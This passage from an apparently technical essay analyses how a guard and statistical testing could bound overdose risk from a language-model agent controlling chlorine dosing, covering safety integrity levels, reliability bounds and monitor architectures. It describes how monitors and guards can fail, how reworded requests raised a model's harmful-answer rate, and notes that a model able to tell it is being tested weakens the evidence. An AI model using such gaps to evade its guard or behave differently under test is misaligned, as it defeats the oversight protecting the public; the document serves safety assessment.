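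The dosing agent takes the place of such a control system, so these limits are the nearest thing in the standards to a rule about how reliable a language model may be assumed to be. A rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour corresponds to one harmful proposal in a million. The assumed rate of one in 10,000 is a hundred times higher, so the limit allows it. If tests of a better model suggested one harmful proposal in a billion, the analyst would still have to assume one in a million, or 0.088 harmful proposals a year, and the guard would have to stop all but one in 88 of them. The standards set these limits for conventional controllers, but there is no obvious reason to trust a language model more.

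The limit on safeguards also applies to the guard. An engineer could claim a risk reduction factor of at most ten for a guard programmed into the plant's ordinary controller, but the plant needs 8,760. The guard therefore has to be a separate safety system with its own hardware.

### Dividing the dosing target

So far the guard's own failures have had the whole 0.001 to themselves. Overdoses can also come from harm within the rules, or from a common-cause failure, such as a faulty flow sensor that misleads the model and the guard together. The operator has to divide the target among these causes, a step called apportionment:

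| Cause | Overdoses a year | What the share requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws and faults in the guard | 0.0004 | The guard wrongly passes at most one harmful proposal in 21,900 |
| Causes shared by model and guard | 0.0003 | At most one overdose in about 3,300 years |
| Harm within the rules | 0.0003 | At most one harmful proposal in 29,200 satisfies every rule |

Dividing the risk target raises the guard's requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3, because its share of 0.0004 a year is 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. In the on-demand column, the requirement would rise from SIL 3 to SIL 4.

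Suppose the flow sensor reads far too high once in ten years. Both the model and a guard that calculates the chlorine concentration would then accept too much chlorine. To keep overdoses from common causes within their share of 0.0003 a year, the plant would have to catch all but three in 1,000 of these sensor faults before they did harm. A second flow meter might achieve that, if the two did not fail together.

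The share for harm within the rules is probably the hardest to support. The guard's original three checks cannot meet it, since they don't account for the water's flow rate. A limit on the calculated concentration might meet it, but showing this would require evidence about the harmful proposals that the limit would still allow.

The standards don't prescribe these shares, and an equal split would be just as legitimate. It makes sense to give larger shares to the causes that are hardest to control. For example, if a proof or thorough testing brought the guard's share down to 0.0001, the operator could double the allowance for harm within the rules from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

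This division gives no share of the risk target to an agent that bypasses the guard or to a false block that causes an overdose. Unless the design excludes both causes, they need shares too, and the other three shares must be smaller.

### Worn parts and mistaken designs

The guard's share covers two kinds of failure that need different evidence. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out or break, and engineers can estimate the rate from records of similar parts. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a programming mistake, and goes away only when someone changes the system's design or use. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) describes how functional safety used to deal mainly with random hardware failures and turned to systematic ones as software took over safety functions.

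In one of Brissaud and Oliveira's hardware examples, a device fails dangerously 2.7 times in a million hours, or about once in 42 years. Its diagnostics detect half of these failures immediately. A test every six months detects 90 percent of the rest, and the remainder stay hidden until a real demand. Over eight years, these figures give an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.0075, which is in the SIL 2 band. Nearly two-thirds of that probability comes from the 5 percent of dangerous failures that neither the diagnostics nor the test detects.

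No such calculation exists for a programming mistake. IEC's draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows developers to claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if they have met all the standard's requirements. For software, those requirements mostly cover how people specify, design, review, test and change the program. Higher levels require stricter methods. IEC 61508 calls the result systematic capability, rated from 1 to 4, and the new edition separates it more clearly from the SIL that a function needs.

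One of the stricter methods requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the dosing guard's range check, step check and interlock count as one condition each, four tests are enough: one where all three conditions hold, and three where exactly one fails. These tests would expose an interlock that the programmer forgot to connect, but could easily miss a flaw that appears only after the flow sensor restarts. We therefore have good reason to expect few mistakes in a guard developed to SIL 3, but nobody has measured its rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour.

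The standard also forbids claiming a pfd below 10⁻⁵, or fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, for a single safety system. According to IEC's draft, these limits reflect what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and simpler designs might do better. A guard that makes only a few comparisons could be one of those designs, if its sensors and output circuits are equally simple.

### Reading a level as a measurement

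Critics complain that people treat a SIL as a measured failure rate. The reasoning can become circular. A program is called SIL 3 because its developers followed the SIL 3 process, and people then conclude that its failure rate must be in the SIL 3 band. Suppliers also advertise "SIL 3 software", although a SIL applies to a complete safety function. At the dosing plant, that function includes the flow sensor, the guard and whatever stops the pump.

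Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, go further and reject most failure rates for software. They cite DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, which has its own development levels and warns that a level does not imply a failure rate. They also argue that a clean record can mislead. In one of their examples, a program's counter returns to zero after reaching 65,535 and causes an error. A dosing guard that counted proposals this way would work perfectly for about nine months and then fail. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running in March 2016, completes 35,040 hours without a failure, and fails the next day.

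Supporters of software failure rates, including Ladkin and Littlewood (2016), whom Daniels and Tudor cite, give the same reply as Bloomfield and colleagues, that the uncertainty lies in when the triggering input will arrive. IEC 61508 partly supports this view. One of its annexes lists how much failure-free experience would qualify an existing program for each level. For SIL 3, the figure is 46,000 demands without a failure, at 99 percent confidence. The dosing guard would take over 5,000 years to receive that many demands in service, so engineers would have to simulate them.

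The counter and leap-day examples show how much this approach depends on the test conditions, but they don't refute it. A test programme that never reached the 65,536th proposal did not match the operating profile, and supporters of failure rates would agree that it proved little. Supporters and critics disagree about whether anyone can know that the profile is complete, which seems doubtful for a large program. The objection is weaker for a guard with three rules, because an engineer can list everything it stores, including counters and dates, and test each at its limits.

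A more modest defence of SILs is that developers can use them to decide how much care a function deserves, and engineers can use them to divide a target before anything exists to test. On this view, SILs were never meant as measurements. According to IEC's draft, its requirements for systematic faults come from industrial experience and judgement. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a development process, but a weak one for telling a town that the guard will cause 0.0004 overdoses a year. To support that claim, the operator should add evidence about the particular guard.

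### How cars and aircraft share a requirement

Other industries have rules for pairing a less trustworthy component with a more trustworthy one. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D. Below A is QM (quality management), for which ordinary good practice is enough. Engineers may split one requirement into two redundant ones if the components that meet them are sufficiently independent. A requirement at D can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. The split reduces the rigour required in development, but the numerical target for random hardware failures still applies to the whole.

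A guarded language model fits the D plus QM split, in which the guard must meet the full requirement and the model is given no safety credit. The B plus B split would require developing the model to ASIL B, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe a similar arrangement in lane-keeping systems. A simple limiter, built to ASIL D, prevents steering so violent that no driver could correct it. The lane-keeping function itself can usually be QM, because the driver can correct a moderate error. They suggest, as an example, that one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable, a rate that is easy to check on the road.

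This simple split works only while a driver is watching. Werling and colleagues developed their framework for a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. Errors within the steering limits can then cause a crash, so the components that perceive the road and control the car also need high integrity. The dosing plant has the same problem, because nobody reviews a new pump setting every six minutes. Werling and colleagues also point out that ISO 26262 assumes a safe specification. If the specification for an automated car omits potholes, the standard does not require anyone to check how the car handles them. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this automotive form of harm within the rules.

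Aircraft guidance requires more of the weaker component. Software levels run from E to A, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. ARP4754A, a guideline from the engineering society SAE, accepts a Level C channel with a Level A monitor if the two are independent, but the channel may not be below Level C. Level C requires developers to specify what the software must do and test the code against that specification. It is hard to see how a language model could comply, since its developers never specify its response to each situation. These levels also imply no failure rates, so the pairing gives no number to multiply in a risk calculation.

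### Whether a language model can have a level

TR 5469 found that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and that some explicitly prohibited it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* likewise reports that railways do not currently use AI where they need the higher SILs. TR 5469 offers guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards.
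- Class II needs additional methods, but suitable ones are available.
- Class III has no known methods that would be sufficient.

A language model most plausibly belongs to class III. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* why following the SIL process would not help. The process relies on developers being able to determine a system's behavior through its design, but the developers of a learned model design how it learns without determining what it will learn.

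The new standards will not soon change this. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, says in *Standards Development* that it expects publication in early 2027. The 2025 draft applies to class I, and to class II in combination with the new TS 22440 series, but not to class III. Under the draft, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A supplier might therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for language models, although the rating would describe the computer's faults and not the model's answers.

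TS 22440 is unfinished. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists the third part, which contains worked examples, as still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. The second part is more relevant to guards. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* includes guidance on using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI.

A developer who tries the statistical route instead would still have to meet the rest of IEC 61508. The annex that describes this route sets a threshold of only 460 failure-free demands for SIL 1, but it is advisory. For now, a language model cannot have a SIL, but a safety function that restrains it can.

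A language model can still help to build the safety function. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used one to turn a machinery safety standard into a rule that a robot must keep a minimum distance from people. Engineers are supposed to verify the rule, and a fixed program applies it in operation. The measured distance comes from a neural network that detects people in camera images, so the program can apply the rule perfectly and still fail to stop the robot for someone the network missed. If a language model drafted the dosing rules, its mistakes would become systematic faults in the guard or gaps in the guard's rules, and would count against the shares of the risk target set aside for them.

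TR 5469 also grades AI by how it is used. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises the scale, which runs from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where AI is outside the safety function. At level D, the AI cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two and constrained the AI's behaviour, so existing standards can handle the risk. The dosing agent comes closest to level D, but it and its guard could still fail from a common cause, because level D allows the AI and the safety function to share inputs, as they do in the hydrogen system. A shared flow sensor could give the dosing agent and its guard the same wrong reading.

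Level D is also hard to reconcile with the calculation for the pump. If the model has no bearing on safety, the operator should be able to assume that every proposal it makes is harmful. The guard would then face 87,600 demands a year. Even if it were allotted the whole 0.001, it could fail on only one demand in 87.6 million, far below the floor of 10⁻⁵ that the standard sets for a single system. The less demanding figure of one in 8,760 depends on the model making no more than one harmful proposal in 10,000, which no SIL can guarantee.

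## How testing bounds the rate of harmful proposals

The dosing plant's calculations assume that at most one in 10,000 of the agent's proposals would cause an overdose. No standard gives this figure for a language model, so the operator has to measure it. The simplest way is to let the model make many proposals, in a simulator or behind the guard, and count how many would have done harm.

### Thirty thousand clean proposals

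Suppose each proposal is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n proposals in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence rules out every value of p that would give such a clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is

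p ≈ 3/n.

The operator therefore needs 30,000 clean proposals to show that p is at most one in 10,000. At ten an hour, that takes 3,000 hours, or about four months. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the operator needs 46,000 clean proposals, the same as the number of failure-free demands that IEC 61508 lists for SIL 3. If one proposal during the test is harmful, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the operator needs about 47,000 proposals to support the original claim.

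The 95 percent confidence level describes the testing method. If the true rate p were above one in 10,000, fewer than one such test in 20 would finish without a harmful proposal. The probability that p is below that bound need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

Four months of testing is practical, but the same rule requires impractically long tests for the other parts of the target. The target allows harm within the rules to cause 0.0003 overdoses a year, or one in 292 million proposals. Showing directly that the rate is this low would take 876 million clean proposals, or 10,000 years at the pump's normal pace.

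### A billionth an hour

Aircraft makers face a harder version of this problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. By the rule above, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours, or 342,000 years, of testing without a catastrophic failure.

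Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar answer by calculating how long a tester would wait to see one failure. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

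Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of prediction. An observer who starts with no information and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting another t hours. This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so an even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours without failure. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must have nearly that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

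Repairing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the same kind of trend for six experimental programs and estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the flight requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not.

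Systems that act slowly but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour and 16 months for one that receives one a day. They set such cases aside because flight controls need ten or more inputs a second. The dosing agent, however, acts only every six minutes. If simulating a proposal takes five seconds, 1,000 copies of the model can simulate 876 million proposals in about 51 days.

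An operator may be able to run enough tests, but the quality of those tests can still limit confidence in the results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Confidence is then limited by other doubts, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that checks the results recognises a failure. They also deny ever having set a fixed ceiling on what testing can show, though others had credited them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The reliability an assessor can claim depends on the system and the budget.

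Testing the parts separately takes even fewer tests if the parts fail independently. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Combining these results gives a 0.000011 probability that the car fails to brake. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. However, three misses in total are far too few to check whether the sensors fail independently.

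### What the assessor believed beforehand

In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor states their starting beliefs as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the test results. A flat prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after 30,000 clean proposals it gives almost the same 95 percent bound of one in 10,000. Before any testing, a flat prior gives only a one-in-10,000 chance that p is below that bound, so it is less neutral than it may look. Another assessor might start with much more weight on low values of p and reach a much lower bound from the same test.

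Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor asserts only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with those assertions.

Suppose the assessor will say only that, with confidence θ, p is no more than ε, set at one in 100,000. The claim to support is that p is below b, set at one in 10,000. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, because that is the acceptable value least likely to produce a clean run. It puts all the remaining probability at b, because that is the unacceptable value most likely to produce one. After n clean proposals, the confidence in the claim is

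θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For the pump this gives:

| Confidence before the test that p is at most one in 100,000 | Confidence after 30,000 clean proposals that p is below one in 10,000 | Clean proposals needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 98 percent | 20,500 |
| 50 percent | 94 percent | 32,700 |
| 10 percent | 62 percent | 57,100 |

At this level, a sceptic can make up for weak starting beliefs with a few more months of testing, and strong starting beliefs are hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n of its past projects. With no other information, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 percent after ten successes. An operator installing one of the first dosing agents has no comparable past projects, so cannot justify even that figure.

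*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) extended the approach to predictions about future operation, including cases where the test produced failures. With a flat prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean demands to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will succeed. Another assessor might assert only how much of the flat prior's probability falls in each of three ranges of failure probability (up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that). The worst prior that fits those assertions requires 46,861 clean demands. If one demand fails during the test, the totals become 9,229 and 52,320. The gap comes from the shape of the prior inside each range, for which assessors seldom have evidence.

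In some cases, after a failure, no number of later successes can support the claim. If the middle range extended to one in 1,000, the worst prior could place p at that value, where the chance of 46 successes in a row is only 95.5 percent. The prediction would then stay below 99 percent. A plant that expects occasional harmful proposals during testing should therefore decide beforehand which narrower ranges its evidence can support.

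### When a long clean run loses its value

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens if the assessor slightly doubts that the trials are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x that a given trial fails and the probability λ that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures cluster, and if λ is 1, every trial has the same result as the first.

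When λ is 1, a long enough clean record can favour a worse system over a better one. A system with x at one in 10,000 and λ at 1 has a 99.99 percent chance of a clean record, however long the test runs. A better system, with independent failures at one in 100,000, has a 37 percent chance of completing 100,000 trials without a failure and less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500,000.

Suppose the pump's assessor starts with 75 percent confidence, as in the first row of the table, but allows a 1 percent chance that the trials are positively correlated. By Salako and Zhao's method, confidence in the one-in-10,000 claim rises to about 97.5 percent after 54,000 clean proposals, then falls to 79 percent after 300,000, which is more than three years of operation, and to 34 percent after 500,000. In one of Salako and Zhao's own examples, 100,000 clean tests support a 99 percent confidence bound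 of 0.000047 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor allows a 0.35 percent chance of positive correlation, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

The decline comes from assuming the worst case, and an assessor who could also justify some confidence in much smaller values of p would delay it for a long time. But it reflects a sensible suspicion that a test record is without failures only because the test cases were too easy or the checking program missed the failures. More tests of the same kind cannot show whether either happened. The operator would do better to give the checker some proposals known to be harmful and see whether it catches them.

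Salako and Zhao found that the decline disappears if the system might have no faults at all. A perfect system always produces a clean record, so a longer clean record never makes perfection a less likely explanation. If the assessor were 75 percent confident that p is exactly zero, confidence in the claim would level off at 98.7 percent. This exception could apply to a guard with three rules, but hardly to a model that picks its words at random and so gives a great many outputs some small probability. Salako and Zhao likewise assume that self-driving software, which relies on machine learning, cannot be free of faults.

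A few failures can also help, because a failure followed by a success shows that λ is not 1. Confidence can then grow towards certainty again, although this takes far more testing.

### What counts as one trial

The first difficulty with a language model is that proposals in the same run depend on one another. The model usually reads its own earlier steps, so if it misreads the flow units early in the day, the mistake may affect every setting for the rest of the day. If each run lasts a day and contains 240 proposals, the 30,000 clean proposals amount to 125 clean days. If the days are independent, 3/125 gives a bound of one bad day in 42. But all 240 proposals on a bad day could be harmful, so the bound on harmful proposals is also one in 42, which is 240 times weaker than the one in 10,000 for independent proposals. Testing many short, separate runs would give a tighter bound per proposal,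 but it would miss mistakes that build up over a day.

The rule still holds when the model's answers are random, provided the tester draws a fresh situation and a fresh answer each time. If the operator instead runs 300 recorded situations 100 times each, the 30,000 harmless proposals give good evidence about those 300 situations but much less about other situations. As many as one situation in 100 could still always lead to a harmful proposal.

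Asking a model only once in each situation can also miss harmful answers that it gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose its most probable next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. Testing without random sampling would therefore provide little information about the risk from a model that uses random sampling in operation.

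Testing also requires a judge, either a person or a program, to decide which proposals are harmful. If the judge misses one harmful proposal in five at random, the operator can compensate by testing 37,500 proposals instead of 30,000. But no number of tests will reveal a type of harm that the judge always misses. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless proposal in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in a test of 30,000 harmless proposals, and a person would have to investigate each one. In the pump example, the judge can be a formula that calculates the chlorine concentration from the simulator's true flow. Angell and colleagues had to rely on language models to judge whether an answer was harmful, and they list this as a source of error.

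Finally, the test inputs have to resemble those the agent receives in use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Microsoft's model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. A dosing agent may also respond differently when the label on a sensor reading changes. Rare conditions are a problem even when the wording stays the same. If storms account for 1 percent of the pump's proposals, a representative test of 30,000 contains only 300 from storms, enough to show that at most one storm proposal in 100 is harmful. The operator can simulate extra storms and weight the results by how often storms occur, but then the claim also depends on the weather records.

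A test record without harmful proposals is evidence only about the version of the model that produced it, and it is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

### Modelling the steps as a Markov chain

An assessor can try to model how each step leads to the next instead of assuming that steps are independent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. An expert first chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The program then counts the moves between states in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on in 31 of those cases, so that move gets a probability of 17 percent.

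The program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot will never enter an unsafe state from its current state. If the chance falls below a threshold, the program warns the agent or stops it. In simulated household tasks without this monitor, the agent ended up in an unsafe state in 41 percent of runs. Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold cut that to 2.6 percent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 59 to 10 percent. When the program warned the agent at the same threshold instead, unsafe states occurred in 14 percent of runs and the agent completed 48 percent of tasks.

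This makes ProbGuard a useful early warning, but its guarantee is much too imprecise for the pump. With enough recorded runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value, with 95 percent confidence. Wang and colleagues calculate that this takes from 530 to 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and that a weaker guarantee takes from 185 to 1,016 runs in simulated driving. They used 30 runs for each task or driving scenario. By their formula, reducing the error from 0.1 to one in 10,000 would take between about a thousand and a million times as many observations of each state.

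The probability of a move that nobody has observed is especially hard to estimate. For the household tasks, the program adds one imaginary observation to every move that the expert considers possible. If the robot has visited a state 184 times and four moves are possible from it, a move it has never made there gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5 percent. For driving, the program gives such moves a probability of zero. The pump's operator needs to know about the rare event, but neither figure comes from data about it.

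The guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the present state. A chain for the dosing plant might record the flow and the pump setting but omit a mistaken instruction that the agent read an hour ago. Two runs in the same recorded state could carry very different risks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers errors from having too few runs but not from a poor choice of states.

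### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

Other researchers try to make rare outputs common enough to count. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe copy of a model by adjusting its internal signals in the direction that separates harmful examples from harmless ones. They sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. Suppose a harmful answer has a one-in-10,000 chance in the original and a one-in-ten chance in the copy. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimated rate is therefore 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

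The researchers could check the method's estimates only where ordinary counting works. They compared them with counts from 10,000 answers per request, which are unreliable at low probabilities, and left out requests for which the count was zero. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which they did not confirm by counting. If the unsafe copy rarely produces a type of harm that the original is prone to, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples will not show the error. The method also needs access to the model's internal weights, which an operator who rents a model over the internet does not have. The experiments covered only single answers, not long runs of actions.

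In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They measure the probability that each test request produces a particular bad output. They then fit a straight line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. They use tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000.

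The forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Of the forecasts, 34 percent were too low. A safety integrity level spans only a factor of ten, so an average error could move a system more than one level up or down. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution.

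For still rarer events, researchers have worked mainly with toy models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often models of one, two or four layers would output a particular word fragment, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of those at each stage reaches the next, the sixth stage has a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the program generates new cases from those that reached it, so it doesn't have to wait for the whole sequence to happen by chance.

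Among the competing methods, those that searched for inputs often found none that triggered the event and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that worked on the model's internal signals tended to overestimate, an error that a water company would presumably prefer. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted about equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty.

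None of these methods yet gives the pump's operator an upper bound with a stated confidence for an agent that acts over many steps, though they could show which situations deserve the most testing. The operator should establish the figure of one in 10,000 by ordinary counting, which is feasible at that rate.

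## Combining a fallible model with a guard that may be flawless

The operator of the dosing plant can show by counting that at most one in 10,000 of the model's proposals is harmful, or 8.76 a year. To support the claim, the operator also needs a number for the guard and a valid way to combine the two numbers. Littlewood and Rushby provide a method for systems that pair a complicated component that is certain to fail eventually with one so simple that it may have no flaws.

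Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that went through licensing in the early 1990s. Either of two systems could shut down its reactor. The primary ran about 100,000 lines of software, and the secondary was hard-wired and much simpler. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. The regulators settled for 0.001, partly because the hard-wired system could support a stronger claim. Tests later confirmed the 0.001, but nobody had a formal rule for combining it with the belief that the hard-wired system had no design flaws.

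### Why multiplying two failure probabilities goes wrong

Layers-of-protection analysis would multiply the two components' failure probabilities, which is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose a flow sensor restarts before one in 1,000 proposals. The model makes a harmful proposal after one restart in ten and at no other time, so one in 10,000 of its proposals is harmful. The guard has a flaw that makes it allow any proposal made just after a restart, so it fails for one proposal in 1,000. Multiplying these probabilities gives one overdose in 10 million proposals. The true rate is one in 10,000, because the guard allows every harmful proposal the model makes.

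Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different number for the simple component. They call a component perfect if it never breaks its critical safety requirement, however long it runs. A perfect dosing guard never allows a proposal that breaks one of its rules. The definition covers only the guard's design, not failures caused by worn parts.

Let A be the complicated component and B the simple one, and suppose the system is safe on any demand that either of them handles correctly. The argument has five steps:

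1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. In the other three combinations, either A works or B is perfect, and the system is safe.
2. An imperfect B might still work on this demand. The assessor assumes the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
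4. B's imperfection is a fixed property of B. It is the same on every demand, so it carries no information about whether A will fail on this one. P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) is therefore just P(A fails).
5. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most pA × pB, where pA is A's pfd and pB is B's probability of imperfection.

This argument doesn't require A and B to fail independently, because step 2 allows for the worst coincidence of failures. In the sensor example the guard certainly has a flaw, so pB is 1 and the bound is one in 10,000, which is exactly right. If the assessor instead thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that the guard had such a flaw, the bound would be one in 10 million. That matches the result of the invalid multiplication but describes a different risk. In this case the guard is almost certainly flawless, but if it isn't, it may fail on every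 harmful proposal.

### Shared causes and false blocks

The argument treats pA and pB as known numbers, but an assessor has only estimates, and one estimate may influence the other. Someone who sees A fail repeatedly in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is something that A and B have in common, such as a shared sensor or a misread requirement. They set aside a probability C for these causes and assume that, if one exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes

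C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB, leaving out shared causes. Their example uses 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for PA and 0.01 for PB, which gives a pfd of about 0.00002. Half of this comes from C. Even if PA and PB were both 0.0001, the bound would fall only to about 0.00001, so better components would hardly help unless C also became smaller.

A reactor's two shutdown systems wait for the same emergency. The dosing model, by contrast, works all the time, and its own mistakes create the demands on the guard. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a monitored architecture, an arrangement that aircraft designers also use. It needs a rate for the operating component instead of a pfd:

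rate of harm ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

Here FA is the rate at which the operating component acts unsafely, PB1 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could let an unsafe action through, and M1 is the rate of harm from mechanisms that both components use.

A monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, which for a guard means a false block. The corresponding bound is

rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2.

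PB2 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes false alarms, FB2 is the rate of false alarms if it does, and M2 covers shared mechanisms. The operating component's failure rate does not appear, because the monitor can raise a false alarm while that component is working perfectly. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that PB2 might have to be as low as 0.000001 where false alarms are dangerous, whereas they consider 0.001 a useful value for PB1. PB2 could be higher if tests showed that even a flawed monitor rarely raises a false alarm.

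At the dosing plant, suppose a flawed guard would wrongly block one harmless proposal in 1,000, or about 88 a year. With PB2 at 0.001, the average is 0.088 false blocks a year. If one false block in 100 leads to an overdose, false blocks cause an average of 0.00088 overdoses a year, more than twice the guard's entire share of 0.0004. These figures cover only blocks that contradict the guard's own rules. A perfect guard would still make the harmful blocks that the step limit requires.

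### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

An assessor may be fairly sure that a guard's probability of imperfection is small without knowing its value, even though any particular guard either has a flaw or does not. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) imagine an urn containing every program that a given team and development process might have produced for the job. Building the guard amounts to drawing one program from the urn, and the probability of imperfection is the chance of drawing a flawed one.

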